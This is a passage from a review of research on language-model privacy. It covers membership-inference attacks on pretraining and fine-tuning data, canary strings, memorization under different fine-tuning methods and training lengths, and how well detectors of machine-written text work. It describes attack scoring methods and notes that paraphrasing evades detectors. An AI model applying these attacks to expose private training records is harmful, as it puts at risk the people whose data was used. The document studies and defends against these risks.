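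This criticism does little to weaken the two papers' main results. Mattern and colleagues divided each collection into members and non-members before fine-tuning, and Meeus and colleagues cite that experiment as a controlled setup. The criticism applies to the medical-notes paper only where it uses i2b2. But the near-copy test did no better on Pythia when Meeus and colleagues ran it, with AUCs from 0.484 to 0.530 across six kinds of text.

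### Stronger attacks since 2025

The near-chance results could mean either that pretraining data leave too little trace or that the tests were too weak. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, again including Mireshghallah, trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using 128 in each attack. With that many models, an attacker can see how the loss on a text varies among models trained on it and among models that weren't.

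The attack clearly beat guessing, but under typical training conditions its AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had a billion parameters. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. So some of the earlier failure was due to weak tests, but much of it seems to come from how developers pretrain models. A billion parameters is tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has run such a compute-intensive attack on a leading model.

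Hayes and colleagues also found that detecting that a model was trained on a text is very different from getting the model to repeat it. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training text that the model was most likely to reproduce, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A high score from the attack is therefore poor evidence that a model will reveal a text to someone who doesn't already have it.

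Fine-tuned models are much more exposed to membership inference. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. They look only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, because training changes little when the model already predicts a word confidently. At the positions they use, training pushes up the probability of the correct word, often without making it the top guess. Their score divides the total upward change at these positions by the total downward change.

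On news text from the collection that Mattern and colleagues used, this test found 39.4% of the members of a small GPT-2's training set at a false positive rate of 1%. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it found 46.7%. The 39.4% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 8.29%, because Ilić and colleagues joined short news items into longer passages and used a smaller training set. But it suggests that the 2023 paper understated the risk. Mattern and colleagues had also tried the original GPT-2 as a reference model, but found only 4.24% of members because they compared the likelihood of whole texts.

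The medical-notes paper's central claim, that measuring leakage by loss alone badly understates it, has therefore held up, and the best attacks still use reference models. Mattern and colleagues were right that an attacker can learn something about fine-tuning data without having any similar data. Later results give less support to their preference for near-copies over reference models, at least when the attacker can download the model the target was fine-tuned from. Both papers tested models with at most a few hundred million parameters, but size alone doesn't explain why the attacks later failed, since fine-tuned models with billions of parameters leak too. Neither paper's results justify claims about what was in a large model's pretraining data.

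### Evidence strong enough for a dispute

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove to writers and publishers that a company trained a model on their work. Convincing evidence requires a known false positive rate, which means knowing how the test would score the text on the same model trained without it. That model doesn't exist and would cost far too much to train. Scoring other people's texts on the existing model is a poor substitute, because those texts may differ in date or style.

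One alternative they recommend is to plant a canary, a random string added to a document before publication. The owner generates many strings in the same way, publishes one and keeps the rest secret. With 999 secret strings, a model that wasn't trained on the document has a one in a thousand chance of assigning the published string the highest probability. Getting a model to memorize the string is difficult, however. Meeus and colleagues tested strings that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A reference-model test had an AUC of 0.70 for strings repeated 1,000 times, but only 0.54 for those repeated ten times.

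Owners of large collections can also combine weak evidence from many documents, much as the medical-notes attack combined a patient's passages. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester combines many documents. This helps a newspaper with a large archive much more than the author of a single article. Both would usually also need the model's probabilities. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, point out that a company can block tests based on probabilities by returning only text.

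## What fine-tuned models memorize, and how small models detect machine-written text

In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how memorization depends on which parameters are fine-tuned and when training stops. They found that training fewer parameters can make a model leak more of its training data, which is a risk when that data includes private records.

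### Which parameters to train

The study used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, most of them in twelve blocks. The last layer, called the head, turns the model's internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next token. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Head tuning freezes the blocks and updates only the head, which takes less compute. Adapter tuning freezes the original parameters and trains small extra modules inside the blocks.

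The researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, newspaper text and 7,180 emails from the energy company Enron, with 20 passes over each dataset. They measured memorization in two ways. One was a membership test that used the original GPT-2 as the reference model and wrongly flagged at most 10% of unseen texts. For the other, they planted the phrase "the secret number is 940955" in the training data 50 times and checked where the model ranked that number among all six-digit numbers. The score is called exposure:

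exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank)

Exposure is near 0 if the number ranks near the bottom and about 20 if it ranks first, in which case an attacker can reliably extract the secret.

The table gives the membership results on Wikipedia, at points in training where the models had roughly similar perplexity on unseen text.

| Method | Parameters trained | Perplexity | Training texts found |
|---|---|---|---|
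| Full fine-tuning | 124.4 million | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| Head only | 38.6 million | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| One block only (four tried) | 7.1 million | 23.35–24.39 | 20.8–22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 million | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 million | 21.75 | 15.2% |

Guessing would find 10%, so most of these methods seem to leak little, while head tuning leaks a lot. Head tuning also leaked by far the most on the membership test for the other two datasets.

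The exposure results are less clear than the paper suggests. Head tuning scored between 10.8 and 12.0, which puts the secret in roughly the top 600 of a million numbers. But the larger adapters scored higher on two of the three datasets, at 14.5 and 12.4. The membership test is therefore the main evidence against head tuning.

The researchers suspected that the position of the trained parameters mattered as well as their number, so they froze the head and trained different sets of six blocks, each set with 42 million parameters. Training every other block gave a better trade-off between perplexity and leakage than training six neighbouring blocks, and both did better than training the head. Their explanation is that a model with trainable parameters spread throughout it learns the general patterns faster, so its perplexity is lower by the time further training only adds memorization.

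A stronger test has since contradicted the low figure for full fine-tuning. Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and ran two tests, both using the original model as a reference. At a false positive rate of 1%, a simple comparison of losses found 5.2% of the training texts, while their own test found 66.3%. The 2022 paper had included a warning that a stronger attack might find more. Ilić and colleagues did not try head tuning, so it is unclear whether it would still be the worst method under their test.

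Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached the opposite conclusion about head tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model generate 1,000 texts, and ran a plagiarism detector on the output. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's outputs paraphrased training data, while head tuning produced almost no plagiarism. But their head tuning also trained the last two blocks, and they didn't compare the methods at equal perplexity. They also measured how much the models repeated training data rather than how well a membership test could detect it.

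How much a model memorizes also depends on the task it is fine-tuned for. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the model T5 the beginnings of training texts and also used a plagiarism detector to compare its outputs with the training data. Fine-tuning T5 to summarize news raised the share of outputs that matched training data from 14.0% to 22.3%, while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews as positive or negative left the share at 0.8%.

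### Does LoRA prevent memorization?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is now a widely used way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes each original table of parameters, W, and trains a correction to it that is the product of two much smaller tables:

new W = W + α × B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning changes a million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so LoRA trains only 32,000 numbers. The constant α scales the correction.

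Ilić and colleagues found that LoRA greatly reduced leakage on a collection of news articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, their test detected 82.6% of GPT-2's training texts after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it detected 99.0% and 17.6%. The protection evidently depends a lot on the data, since their 46.7% result mentioned earlier also came from Llama 2 with the same LoRA settings, but on a different news collection.

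Ilić and colleagues didn't match the models on performance, so some of LoRA's apparent benefit could come from the model learning less. Two other studies made fairer comparisons. *SOFT* (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to the same performance with both methods, and LoRA leaked less, although the strongest attacks still worked. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a LoRA version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters memorized less than a fully fine-tuned one at similar accuracy.

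*Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested LoRA at different ranks on an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in gaps. Higher ranks improved the model's predictions but weakened the privacy protection. So LoRA is a sensible default for private data, but the developer still needs to test the fine-tuned model with a strong attack.

### When to stop training

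In the 2022 study, training had three phases. At first, perplexity on unseen text fell while memorization rose. Perplexity then levelled off, but memorization kept rising. Eventually perplexity began to rise too, the usual sign of overfitting.

Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that if the data are private, continuing to train through the level phase adds risk for little benefit. If perplexity reaches 23.1 after four passes and 23.0 after twelve, for example, the last eight passes barely improve the model but give an attacker much more to find. The version from the fourth pass is therefore the better one to keep. Earlier researchers, who had noticed the same phase in models that classify text, had suggested that a developer could safely stop anywhere in it.

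Later work on larger models supports this advice but shows that stopping early is not enough. Ilić and colleagues found 54.1% of the training texts of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after one pass and 90.2% after three. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that memorization of sensitive details, such as email addresses and diagnoses, kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long as it took to reach the best performance on unseen text. Stopping when that performance peaked avoided much of this memorization, but the remainder was concentrated in rare details that can't be predicted from context.

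One of their experiments shows why. They trained models on 2,000 invented job applications, and for 20 of them (1%) the answer was the applicant's favourite number, a random number that appeared nowhere in the text. A model trained on those 20 examples alone reached its best performance after one pass, because there was no general pattern to learn. In the full dataset, the other 1,980 examples kept improving overall performance for several more passes. Each of those passes also repeated the 20 numbers, so the model memorized them far more strongly. A phone number in an otherwise ordinary email could be memorized in much the same way.

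Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that models memorized more with higher learning rates (larger changes at each training step) and with smaller datasets. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the best point. They advise developers to measure memorization on the sensitive details themselves, since performance on whole texts can look good even when the model leaks a few of those details.

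Stopping training at the best moment probably can't prevent all memorization. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) count a text as memorized once the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss a model trained without that text ever reaches on it. They tested 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, mostly on artificial languages whose rules they controlled. Different texts crossed this line at different times, and usually some crossed it before the model had learned the language as well as it could.

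### Training a model to hide its authors

A developer can also change what training optimizes. Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, tried this with company emails and Reddit posts, using a small model of an older type called an LSTM. As the model reads a text, it condenses the text into a list of numbers. The researchers trained it so that these numbers would reveal as little as possible about the author:

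total loss = prediction loss + λ × privacy loss

A larger λ gives privacy more weight. In one version, a second network predicts the author from the numbers, and the privacy loss falls as its predictions become evenly spread over all authors. The other version, which has no second network, makes the numbers for texts by the same author less alike and those for texts by different authors more alike.

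The researchers planted secrets in the data and compared their methods with differential privacy at similar perplexity. Secrets a user had repeated more than nine times had lower exposure under the new methods, while rarer secrets had about the same exposure under both approaches. Training with the two new methods took 1.06 and 1.80 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 16.44 times for differential privacy. The new methods also spread the loss of performance more evenly between people with many emails and people with few.

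Both new methods made the model's predictions worse. In one comparison on the company emails, perplexity was 51.3 with ordinary training and 69.1 with either new method. The comparison with differential privacy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the added noise was so weak that epsilon was practically infinite, which guarantees nothing. With an epsilon of about 7, perplexity rose to 650. The new methods offer no guarantee either, and they require each text to be labeled with its author.

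Ustaomeroglu and colleagues have since developed a penalty that needs no such labels. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, and train the final model on the other. When the final model gives a token a higher probability than the reference model, the penalty reduces the incentive to raise that probability further. General patterns appear in both halves, so the penalty mostly affects details specific to one record. In the favourite-number experiment, it brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with almost no loss of performance. The team hasn't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

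### DetectGPT and the shape of machine-written text

Mattern and colleagues' membership test flags a text if the model assigns it a much higher probability than slightly altered copies. The same comparison can detect text that a model wrote. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that a model tends to produce wording to which it gives a high probability, so most small changes make the text less likely. People don't choose their words by the model's probabilities. If a model writes "The committee will meet on Tuesday to discuss the budget", changing "discuss" to "examine" probably lowers the sentence's probability. If a person writes "The committee reconvenes Tuesday, budget in tow", replacing "in tow" with something plainer could easily raise it.

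DetectGPT makes up to 100 altered copies of a text, using a second model to replace random two-word stretches covering about 15% of the words. The score is the text's log probability under the suspected model minus the average log probability of the copies. This is essentially the near-copy membership score with the sign reversed, so a high score suggests that the model wrote the text. DetectGPT adjusts the score for how much the copies' log probabilities vary before applying a threshold.

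DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97 on news articles generated by five models with up to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier method that needed no training examples. Its advantage was smaller on Wikipedia-style text and almost disappeared on stories. Detectors that other researchers had trained on many examples did as well on English news but failed on German text.

DetectGPT works best when the suspected model does the scoring, but a teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which model might have written it. Even a teacher who suspected ChatGPT couldn't have used it for scoring when the researchers ran their tests, because its interface didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

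### Why small models made better detectors

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, asked which model should score text to detect machine writing when the model that generated it is unknown. They tested 23 models as detectors of text from 15 others. Each test pool contained 300 human-written passages and 300 machine-written ones, which the generating model produced by continuing the first 20 tokens of human passages.

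OPT-125M, a Meta model with only 125 million parameters, was the best fully trained detector of machine-written text overall. On average, its AUC was only 0.07 below what models achieved on their own text. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT scored 0.58. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Partly trained models were also better detectors than finished ones. When the researchers tested Pythia models saved at different points in training, the final version was consistently the worst. An early version of the 160-million-parameter Pythia came within 0.05 of self-detection on average, slightly closer than OPT-125M.

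The researchers think large models fit human writing more closely and are more selective about machine writing. The larger OPT model often scored human passages as high as machine-written ones, or higher. The small model scored human passages clearly lower than text from models of its own size or larger. The researchers think partly trained models work well for a similar reason, because they haven't yet fitted their training data tightly. The measured scores fit this account, but the study didn't test it by changing one cause at a time.

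### How far to trust a detector

A detector with an AUC of 0.81 can help estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written, but its result is weak evidence against any one person. The study also didn't report how many human-written passages its detectors would flag at a strict threshold.

As with membership tests, when few of the texts are machine-written, many of those that even a much better detector flags will be human-written. If 50 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 59 essays, about a third of them human-written.

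Because the method is related to membership inference, it can also mistake a human-written passage for machine-written text if the scoring model memorized it. Membership inference performs close to chance on pretraining data, which suggests that this error is uncommon for ordinary text, but it could affect famous passages that appear many times in the training data.

Editing makes detection harder. Mitchell and colleagues replaced parts of machine-written news articles with another model's wording, and DetectGPT's AUC stayed above 0.8 until nearly a quarter of the text had changed. Those replacements were random, but someone trying to avoid detection can have a model paraphrase the whole text. Mitchell and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which paraphrasing was effective at evading detectors.

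The 2023 scores are a poor guide to how well detectors work on 2026 models. ChatGPT was the newest of the models that generated text for the detection study, and most of the others were much weaker. Trained detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar models. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, none of the detectors worked on text from every model tested. *TempTest*, a more recent detection paper, argues that methods based on a text's probability will become less effective as models imitate human writing more closely. Its method instead looks for distortions caused by how software picks each word from the model's probabilities.

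Detectors may also make more errors on some groups of writers than on others. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which other detectors were biased against non-native speakers, and they argue that their approach has an advantage here. But they did not test DetectGPT on essays by non-native speakers, so a school has no good reason to assume it would be fair to those students.
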